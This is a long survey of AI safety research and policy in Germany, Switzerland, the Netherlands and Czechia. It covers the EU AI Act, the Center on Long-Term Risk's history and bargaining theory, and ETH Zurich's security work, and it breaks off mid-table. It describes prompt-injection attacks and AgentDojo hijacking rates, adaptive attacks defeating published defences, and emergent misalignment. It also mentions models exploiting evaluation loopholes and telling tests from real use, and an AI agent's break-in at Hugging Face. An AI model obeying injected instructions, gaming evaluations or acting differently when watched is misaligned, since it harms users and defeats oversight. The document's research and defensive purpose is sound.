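# AI safety research and advocacy in Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Central Europe

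## The field, the countries and the institutions involved

AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, above all from the most capable ones. In Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Czechia, people work on it in university groups, small think tanks, protest movements and local clubs, few of which existed before 2020. Nearly all the companies that build the most capable models are American or Chinese. A group in Zurich or Prague can therefore have influence mainly by publishing research that those companies adopt, or by helping to shape the laws, public bodies and public opinion that the companies have to take into account.

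### What AI safety covers

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland all nominated advisers to the report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The risks they cover include misuse by criminals and hostile states, who can use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons. They also include malfunctions, which range from unreliable answers to systems that escape human control. Widespread use can also do damage while every system works as designed, for instance by disrupting the labour market or weakening people's own judgement. A summary by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), gives the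 example of doctors who became worse at detecting tumours after working with AI assistance.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail in two ways. Developers may specify a goal that only approximates what they want. For example, a model trained to give answers that people rate highly can raise its score by sounding right. Even if the goal is sound, the system may learn something else that also fits the training data. An agent trained on a game where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level may keep running right when the coin is elsewhere.

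Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive version, in which people lose control by handing over too many decisions to AI, without any system resisting them. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control could lead to such an outcome, but it is far from the same thing. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July 2026. Experts saw the incident as an example of both loss of control and AI-driven cyberattack. It was a security incident, and how much such incidents reveal about the chance of a catastrophe is disputed.

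### Research, policy, campaigning and community building

Some technical researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, some try to understand how models work internally, and others build safeguards or devise tests for dangerous abilities. They publish at machine learning conferences, and their work matters to the extent that other researchers and developers use it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing harder and a good test result weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

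Policy groups write proposals, answer government consultations and brief officials. They depend on access to officials and a reputation for getting the details right. Their successes are hard to prove because ministries rarely say whose wording they have used. Campaigners appeal to voters and the press with demonstrations, petitions and opinion surveys. They can demand a halt to the training of more powerful models, which a think tank might hesitate to endorse for fear of losing access to ministries.

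Community builders run reading groups, introductory courses and shared offices. The people they bring into the field may join a laboratory, a ministry or a protest years later, so the community builders' contribution is slow to show and easy to overstate.

Many of the early recruits to AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. The movement took its name in Oxford around 2011. Many of its members came to believe that preventing human extinction does more good per euro than almost anything else. Wealthy donors close to the movement, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), paid for AI safety research years before governments did.

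### Catastrophic risks and present harms

People who worry about AI disagree over which risks to prioritise. Those who put catastrophic risk first argue that extinction is irreversible, so safeguards have to be in place before the evidence is complete. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks and loss of control merely because no visible "warning shot" has occurred.

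Some people give priority to the harms AI is already causing. In January 2026, for example, the European Commission opened an investigation into the platform X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Other such harms include discriminatory automated decisions and intrusive surveillance. Critics in this group object that talk of extinction diverts money and ministers' attention from the victims, relies on forecasts that nobody can check, and flatters AI companies by making their products sound all-powerful.

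The disagreement is partly about evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Those who think AI capabilities are rising fast will think waiting is more dangerous, while those who have seen earlier predictions about AI fail may reasonably prefer to work on documented harms. The speed of recent progress has made the latter position harder to hold.

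The other part is about attention, and here the critics have some evidence. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and refers readers to a United Nations panel for the wider concerns. It still deals at length with scams and non-consensual intimate images, and much technical work serves both camps. One example is work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI agent that reads it obeys them against its user's wishes. This can leak someone's data today, and it would matter much more if the agent controlled something important.

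Most groups in the region that describe their work as AI safety focus more on catastrophic risks than on other harms from AI. European law covers both, so it does not determine which they focus on.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, regulates many AI systems according to what people use them for. It has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks. Germany, France and Italy tried to soften the rules for these models during the 2023 negotiations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists what every provider of such a model must produce: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. As a guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training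 took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for harms that arise when AI changes how people and institutions behave.

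The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. A common rule of thumb shows what that means in practice. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

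A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the line after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

Computation is a convenient measure because it is easy to determine in advance, but it is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities with less computation. The drafters allowed for this in *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as amended up to July 2026). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. It is currently reviewing the figure. A gap remains for specialised models. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) mention genome models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and argue that a security institute should monitor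 those too.

### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

The Act states companies' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts, some of them from the region, drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice for technology lawyers, lists loss of control and lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons among these risks. The safety and security chapter is closer than anything else in European regulation to the agenda of the groups that put catastrophic risk first.

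The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the German companies Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. The law applies equally to companies that did not sign, but they have to show compliance another way. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that these companies can expect more questions from the Commission.

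Those questions come from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents and, if those do not settle the matter, examine the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require a company to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to take the model off the European market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, though the Office prefers to begin with technical talks and to use these powers where talks fall short. The Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests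 for information*.

The Office's staff is small for the job. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it had 145 people in six teams, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. They did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

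### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain, which is outside the EU, took a different course in 2023 by setting up what is now the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models for risks to national security and public safety, works on safeguards and alignment, and reports its findings to ministers. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to top models. Pralle and colleagues put its annual funding at £66 million.

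The institute has no regulatory powers, so a company may show unreleased work more readily to its scientists, who cannot fine it. But the company can also decline, and Pralle and colleagues point to recent reporting that even the British institute can struggle to see models before release. The AI Office can compel access, but companies have reason to be guarded with it. Germany has followed the British pattern with DE-AISI, its own AI Safety and Security Institute, which the government announced as established on 31 August 2026.

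### The countries and the ten cases

The AI Act applies in Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia, Austria, Poland, Slovakia and Hungary, which are all EU members. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security, which is one reason a country might want an institute of its own alongside the EU's AI Office. Switzerland is outside the EU and the Act does not bind it, but a Swiss company that offers a model on the EU market still has to comply. Swiss policy groups therefore have two audiences: the Swiss government, which is free to choose its own rules, and the EU.

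It is hard to compare the region's safety workforce with those of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, because the available counts of the field estimate staff by organisation and topic but not by city. Figures for AI workers in general are a rough substitute. *Talent in, Talent out*, from the Berlin think tank interface, used a September 2025 dataset of 616 million people, compiled from public professional profiles, job postings and similar sources. It found that Germany was closing in on the United Kingdom for frontier AI talent and that the Netherlands had the most AI researchers and engineers per head in the EU. Germany and Switzerland were also keeping a larger share of the AI professionals they train. The region therefore has plenty of people who could do technical safety research, but the data do not show how many of them do.

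| Case | Place | Started | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Switzerland, later Berlin and London | 2013 | Research |
| AI security group at ETH Zurich | Zurich | 2022 | Technical research |
| Safety groups in the machine learning centre | Tübingen | From 2023 | Technical research |
| Research on human feedback at the University of Amsterdam | Amsterdam | No single date | Technical research |
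| Alignment of Complex Systems group, Charles University | Prague | 2022 | Technical and conceptual research |
| KIRA | Berlin | By 2023 | Policy |
| Pour Demain | Switzerland | 2021 | Policy |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Amsterdam | 2021 | Public information and policy |
| PauseAI | Utrecht, then international | 2023 | Public campaigning |
| Local communities | Berlin, Prague and other cities | Various | Community building |

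## The Swiss foundation that moved to Berlin and London

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the oldest of the ten cases, is now a small research charity in London that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale. It began among young effective altruists around Basel, who at first gave only a small share of their money to AI.

### Beginnings in Basel

In 2012 Lucius Caviola gave a talk at the University of St. Gallen on how to choose a career that does the most good. He later co-founded and directed the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which grew out of two Basel associations. One, GBS Switzerland, was the local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a secular German foundation. In *Effective Altruism*, the foundation announced a joint project with its Swiss chapter on the movement's ideas. The other association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, gained tax-deductible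 status slightly earlier, so some large early donors gave to it instead. According to EAF, local groups at the universities of Basel, Bern and St. Gallen held 40 talks and meetups in 2014. GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved a month later.

Meanwhile, volunteers had started the Foundational Research Institute, later the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), in July 2013. CLR's *Transparency* (2026) lists no expenses for the institute's first year and $28,422 for its second. In 2015, EAF and its predecessors spent 1.12 million francs, 6.5 per cent of it on the institute and 65 per cent on grants to other charities. EAF's priorities then changed quickly, and it allotted the institute half of the 877,918 francs that donors gave in 2016 without naming a project.

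EAF raised much of its money in two ways that larger charities had missed. From 2014 it asked professional poker players to give to effective charities, and it says this raised over $14 million, including more than $3.5 million for work on risks from emerging technologies. Donors in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands could also make tax-deductible gifts to EAF for a purpose they named, and EAF passed the money to charities, most of them American. This service raised over €19 million before it closed in late 2021.

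In 2016 the movement drew criticism in its home town from CEPS, the University of Basel's centre for philanthropy studies. CEPS objected that effective altruists support whatever they can count, which favours standardised aid such as mosquito nets. The objection applies to much of what EAF's donors paid for, but hardly to the research institute, which studied a possible future harm that nobody could count.

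### Berlin, then London

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) opened a headquarters in Berlin in 2016 and grew that year from 13 to more than 25 full-time posts. Its *Our plans for 2017* (2016) reports the opening but gives no reason for it. In May, over 300 people came to EAF's conference in Berlin on reducing suffering, and in October over 250 came to a general effective altruism conference there. The foundation kept its legal seat in Basel.

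The same plan lists "suffering-focused AI safety" as a research field, alongside Swiss ballot initiatives on factory farming and vegan menus. In it, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) admitted that it had taken on too many projects. New management took over at the end of 2016 and, according to EAF's *Annual Review 2017*, spun off the animal campaign Sentience Politics and a related think tank. EAF planned only 11 to 16 full-time posts for 2018. That year it also stopped building the German-speaking movement, a task that the Centre for Effective Altruism and a German network later took over. Its remaining work was mainly research and grants on the worst outcomes from AI.

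That narrower organisation had less reason to be in Berlin. In 2019 it moved its headquarters to Primrose Hill in London, with a team of six. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) explains that London would make it easier to attract and keep staff, and to work with researchers there and in Oxford. Some supporters disliked the decision and thought the leadership had not considered it carefully. CLR conceded that it had explained the move badly.

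London was also expensive. The group had used free office space in Berlin. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), rent and maintenance cost £602,134 in 2024, a quarter of its spending, and it gave up the lease at the end of that year.

The group adopted its new name on 6 March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that "Foundational Research Institute" sounded grandiose for such a small group, and that British law protects the word "institute". Staff and supporters considered more than 600 ideas. They left out "suffering" because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism.

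The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) became an independent British charity in 2021 and had taken over the research of the Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) by early 2022. EAF kept collecting donations for CLR until it entered formal liquidation on 16 December 2024. EAF's German association in Berlin, also called the Effective Altruism Foundation, was no longer active by 2025.

### Why study conflict between AI systems

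The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) calls its subject "s-risks", short for risks of astronomical suffering. The fear is of a future in which great numbers of minds survive in misery, rather than of extinction. The argument for studying s-risks starts from an ethical view. CLR's *About us* states that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, and it counts the suffering of animals and of possible artificial minds. The argument then holds that advanced AI, or whoever controls it, could have the means to do harm far beyond anything in history.

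Such harm might result from malice, accident or conflict. In its 2019 research agenda, written mainly by the statistician Jesse Clifton, the group singled out conflict as among the most important, tractable and neglected of these causes. It worried most about threats. Someone who wants concessions from an opponent who cares about suffering can threaten to cause suffering, and the threat works better the more the opponent cares. The threatener may hope never to carry it out, but a threat only works if it is credible, and one way to make it credible is to give up the ability to back down. The agenda cited the Cold War as a precedent.

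Bargaining between very capable systems can fail, even though both would do better to settle on the terms they expect a fight to produce. In an example with invented numbers, systems A and B must divide a resource worth 100. Each can stay flexible or bind itself irrevocably to a demand for 70. If both bind themselves, their demands total 140, so they fight and the resource is lost.

| A's gain, B's gain | B stays flexible | B demands 70 |
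|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A demands 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will bind itself. Then A can expect:

- from demanding 70: 70 × (1 − p)
- from staying flexible: 50 × (1 − p) + 30 × p = 50 − 20p

The demand and flexibility have the same expected payoff when p is 0.4. If A puts p at 0.3, it expects 49 from the demand and 44 from flexibility, so it makes the demand. B may reason the same way about A, and then they fight, although each made the better choice on its own estimate.

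Accurate estimates do not remove the problem. If each system binds itself 40 per cent of the time, neither can gain by changing how often it does so, yet they still fight in 16 per cent of cases and average 42 each instead of 50. The chance to commit first makes the problem worse. If A binds itself first and B sees it, B will accept 30 rather than get nothing, so both have a reason to commit before they have learned much about each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who held a grant from CLR's fund, called this the "commitment races" problem in 2019.

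The table includes only A and B. If fighting means carrying out a threat against millions of sentient beings, the table omits their suffering, and a system that does not care about them has no reason to count it. An ordinary bargaining failure could become an s-risk in this way.

One remedy on CLR's agenda is the "surrogate goal". B's designers could make it care about some worthless object as strongly as it cares about preventing suffering. A threatener would gain just as much leverage by threatening the object, and if talks broke down, only the object would be lost. This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever would have happened without it.

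The condition is hard to meet. Suppose A and B agree to replace any fight with a procedure that leaves each of them with 20. If they keep binding themselves 40 per cent of the time, their average rises from 42 to 45.2. But a failed bargain now does less harm, so each has more reason to hold out. The break-even rate of binding rises to two thirds, bargaining breaks down in 44 per cent of cases, and the average falls to about 37, below the 42 they would get without the agreement.

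### Objections to the focus on suffering

Many people would reject the ethical starting point. If great happiness can make up for great suffering, then preventing extinction, or making a good future better, may deserve the effort instead. CLR has lost staff over this disagreement. *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025) announced the interim research director's departure after six months in the role and attributed it largely to ethical differences with CLR's values.

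CLR told donors in 2019 that its ethical premise was only one reason to support its work. A person who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could still support the work if s-risks are not much less likely than very good futures, or if the subject is so neglected that a small amount of money can achieve a lot. This is a fair reply, but it relies on forecasts that are very hard to test instead of a moral premise.

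One worry is that someone who puts suffering first might come to see extinction as a relief. CLR has tried to prevent this by committing to cooperate with people who hold other values and by rejecting violence. Until 2018, researchers on s-risks and researchers on extinction had worked together little. In 2019, CLR and Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, drew up guidelines for both groups. CLR asked writers in its guidelines to be more nuanced about pessimistic views of the future, and Beckstead encouraged the wider movement in his to mention the concerns of people who prioritise s-risks. CLR expected the guidelines to attract more interest from large funders, and counted a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy as an example. Some people in its network complained that it had not consulted them properly.

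The most damaging objection came from Clifton, who stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton reported being increasingly convinced that we are "clueless" about whether work against s-risks lowers or raises expected total suffering. Another participant in the discussion thought that people can improve the far future only negligibly, and preferred to judge actions by their effects over roughly the first hundred years.

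Clifton's doubt is hard to dismiss because, in the bargaining example, a well-meant agreement between A and B produced more breakdowns. CLR has a research programme on this problem, called "strategic readiness", in which it tries to establish when an intervention would help and when it would backfire. Much of that work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether it answers Clifton's doubt.

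### The funder in Basel

Macroscopic Ventures, a much richer organisation with ties to CLR, is based in Basel. It started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023). It took its current name in early 2025. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) puts its grants in 2025 at around $30 million and lists its concerns as conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. It has a team of 14, according to *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the jobs site Idealist. Macroscopic funds research on AI risk and has also invested in a company that builds frontier models, Anthropic, in two of its early funding rounds.

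Its best-known gift is the $15 million it committed in May 2021 to launch the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on making advanced AI systems better at cooperating. Another $3 million helped Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh set up a laboratory on the same subject under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Through these grants, work on a question close to CLR's own spread well beyond the group that first raised it.

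CLR is still closely tied to two of its funders, though. Macroscopic funds CLR, CLR has advised Macroscopic on its grants, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has helped pay for CLR's experiments on what makes AI models spiteful. Grants from these two funders are therefore weak evidence of what people outside the network think of CLR's work.

### Experiments on language models

In 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) admitted that it had written and published less than it intended, and for years much of its research circulated only as internal papers. Its *2025 Plans* aimed to change this. Many promising measures against s-risks would depend on AI companies, safety institutes and other safety researchers, so CLR needed a reputation among them and chose to build one through experiments on language models.

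These have found more users than the bargaining theory. CLR's Niels Warncke was a lead author of the original paper on "emergent misalignment", which showed that training a model on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure computer code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) cites follow-up studies by OpenAI and Anthropic. CLR also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. Researchers explicitly instruct the model to behave badly during training, so it learns to do so on request and behaves better once the instructions are removed. Anthropic found that the technique prevents models that learn to cheat on their training tasks from becoming more broadly misaligned. In 2026 CLR published an improved version of the technique and a paper on a factor that confounds some of the earlier results.

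CLR's income fell from £3.38 million in 2022 to £2.31 million in 2024, when it had 17 employees, according to its entry in the English charity register, the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. CLR's *2025 Budget* forecast £1.97 million. For 2026, CLR sought another $400,000, mainly to hire researchers.

Tristan Cook now runs the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and Warncke leads the experiments. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says that Warncke's team will concentrate on malevolent "personas", the characters that a model can take on in training. Malevolence had been the second priority in CLR's plans for 2021. Bargaining remains the other half of the programme. In February 2026 CLR held a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely, where outside guests said the concepts still needed work. It published a revised agenda in April and has begun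 testing whether models make rash commitments that would rule out such improvements. Progress is slow because very few people work on it, so in August CLR ran a four-week online course to find more.

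## ETH Zurich: security research applied to AI agents

Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university of technology, has experimented on AI models from the start, unlike the Center on Long-Term Risk, which began with an ethical argument and came to experiments on language models late. The group's background is in computer security, where researchers usually test whether a system is safe by attacking it.

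Tramèr earned his doctorate at Stanford under the cryptographer Dan Boneh, spent a year at the research division Google Brain and started his group, the SPY Lab (Secure and Private AI), in 2022. According to the Foresight Institute's profile, *Florian Tramer*, he aims to understand and reduce long-term threats to users' safety and privacy.

### Attackers who know the defence

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. Machine learning researchers took longer to adopt this assumption. In the 2010s they found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and they published many defences. These typically stopped known attacks but failed against "adaptive" attacks, which were designed to beat a specific defence.

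In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. The inventors had tried to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but not thoroughly enough. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so the team concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated. One of the four researchers, Wieland Brendel, worked at the University of Tübingen.

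Five years later Tramèr took part in a similar exercise on language models, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve recent defences. Their attacks succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

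Researchers outside AI companies may not be able to keep breaking defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that adaptive attacks broke more than 50 earlier defences, but predicts that this will not happen again with language models, because the models are so expensive to run and the attacks on them so inefficient. Nasr and colleagues did break the defences, but their result is only partial evidence against that forecast, because most of them worked for companies that can afford the computation.

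### Prompt injection and AgentDojo

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails or web pages it has to read as one stream of text. Prompt injection works because the model cannot reliably tell which parts of that text are instructions to follow and which are only material to read.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits a mixture of trusted commands and untrusted data. An attacker can only make a chatbot without tools mislead its user, but can make an agent with access to a bank account send money to a stranger.

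To measure the problem, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces, stocked them with invented emails, files and accounts, and gave agents 74 tools to work with. Some of the team worked at Invariant Labs, a company that Tramèr and his ETH colleague Martin Vechev advise. A user task might be to pay a bill or book a hotel. An attacker's goal might be to obtain a security code or transfer money. Within each workplace the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal:

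| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| **Total** | **97** | **27** | **629** |

After each run, ordinary software inspects the workplace to check, for example, whether the money has moved. Many other benchmarks use a second language model to judge the result, which a good injection might also fool. AgentDojo has three measures: the share of user tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task properly despite an attack, and the share in which the attacker succeeds. An attacker would never succeed against an agent that does nothing, so the third measure means little without the other two.

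Debenedetti and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models solved fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks even without an attack. A generic attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 46 per cent of cases overall and 92 per cent of those in the Slack workplace, where attackers control much of what the agent reads. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, perhaps because weaker models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

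One simple defence cut the attackers' success rate to 7.5 per cent. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, it chooses the tools it needs for the task and gives up access to the rest, so an agent that only has to summarise emails cannot send any. The defence does not help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17 per cent of the test cases.

### Newer scores and government tests

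Government agencies soon began using AgentDojo. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on it and published the results in January 2025. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest standard attack worked in 11 per cent of cases. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, and the best of these worked in 81 per cent. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five attackers' goals, from 57 per cent with one attempt at each to 80 per cent with 25. CAISI also fixed faults in AgentDojo, added more dangerous scenarios and published the improved version.

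A single score can also mislead because a model's vulnerability can depend on where an attack is placed. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo, placing the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Gemini 3 Flash gave in to 8.8 per cent of attacks in tool outputs and 74.6 per cent of those in tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9 and 6.8 per cent. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the safer model depended on where the text was placed, so a buyer choosing between two models might easily choose wrongly. For most models, though, the usual test missed little, and the median underestimate of the risk was 1.4 percentage points.

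By 2026 AgentDojo offered more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attacks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Researchers now also use harder benchmarks, such as AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo. In AgentDyn, some third-party instructions are helpful and the agent should follow them. This is closer to office work, where an assistant can't be useful if it avoids attacks by ignoring every request in an email.

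According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attackers succeeded at least once against each of 13 frontier models in a public competition with more than 400 participants and over 250,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have been uneven in adopting adaptive testing, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's behaviour. In 2026, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, Anthropic published results from such testing, while OpenAI gave one robustness score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks.

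### CaMeL: keeping the plan away from the data

Most defences train the model to resist injections or add a second model to detect them. Both lower the odds of a successful attack, but Willison objects that in security 99 per cent is a failing grade. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred of them succeeds at least once with probability

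1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

In June 2026, after about 6,000 attempts to attack one system had failed, Willison (2026) accepted that training had made attacks much harder. He still advised against using such an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

Edoardo Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL limits what an injection can do even if it fools a model. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, in which a "privileged" model plans and a "quarantined" model reads. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes.

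1. The privileged model sees this request and nothing else. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only hand back the name and the address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address now carries a label showing that it came from the notes, which somebody else may have edited.
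4. Before the document goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the address belongs to a trusted contact, it sends the document. If not, it can refuse or ask the user.

An attacker who has tampered with the notes may get the quarantined model to return a false address. Willison's original design would then have sent the document to the attacker, because the attack changes the address without changing the plan. CaMeL's check in the last step prevents this.

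With its security guarantee in place, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users who face too many requests for approval may start to approve everything. A request such as "do what my landlord's email asks" is hard to handle for any design that plans before reading the email.

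The separation also does not prevent misleading data from affecting the result. Debenedetti and colleagues had already described this problem in 2024. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, the text of one listing may lead the model that reads it to recommend that hotel, so the user gets bad advice even though the plan runs exactly as intended.

The security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed CaMeL as an apparently important advance (*Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*), and Willison called it the first credible mitigation that did not simply add more AI. Others have started to work on its weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies its use of Python as one, because features of the language make it hard to prove, before a program runs, where the data will go. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about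 the order of events, so that software can check a plan in advance.

### Checking answers that nobody can verify

AgentDojo's software can tell whether an agent paid the right bill. For a model that is better than any person at its task, nobody may know the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for contradictions instead. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing anything about football. (Lukas Fluri later co-wrote a proof about learned reward functions with researchers in Amsterdam.)

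The tester chooses a set of questions whose true answers must have a known logical relation, then checks whether the model's answers have it. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but does not show which. Passing proves very little, since a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong.

Chess suited this test because programs have long been far better at it than people. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. In one published example, reorienting the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by 69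 percentage points.

Giving Leela eight times as much search still left between a seventh and a third of the failures. An algorithm that looked for contradictions, as an attacker would, found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did.

Their forecasting test used language models from 2023. The table gives the percentage of cases with a strong contradiction, which for simple probabilities means a gap of more than 20 percentage points. The last column shows the results when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

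| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, asked to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
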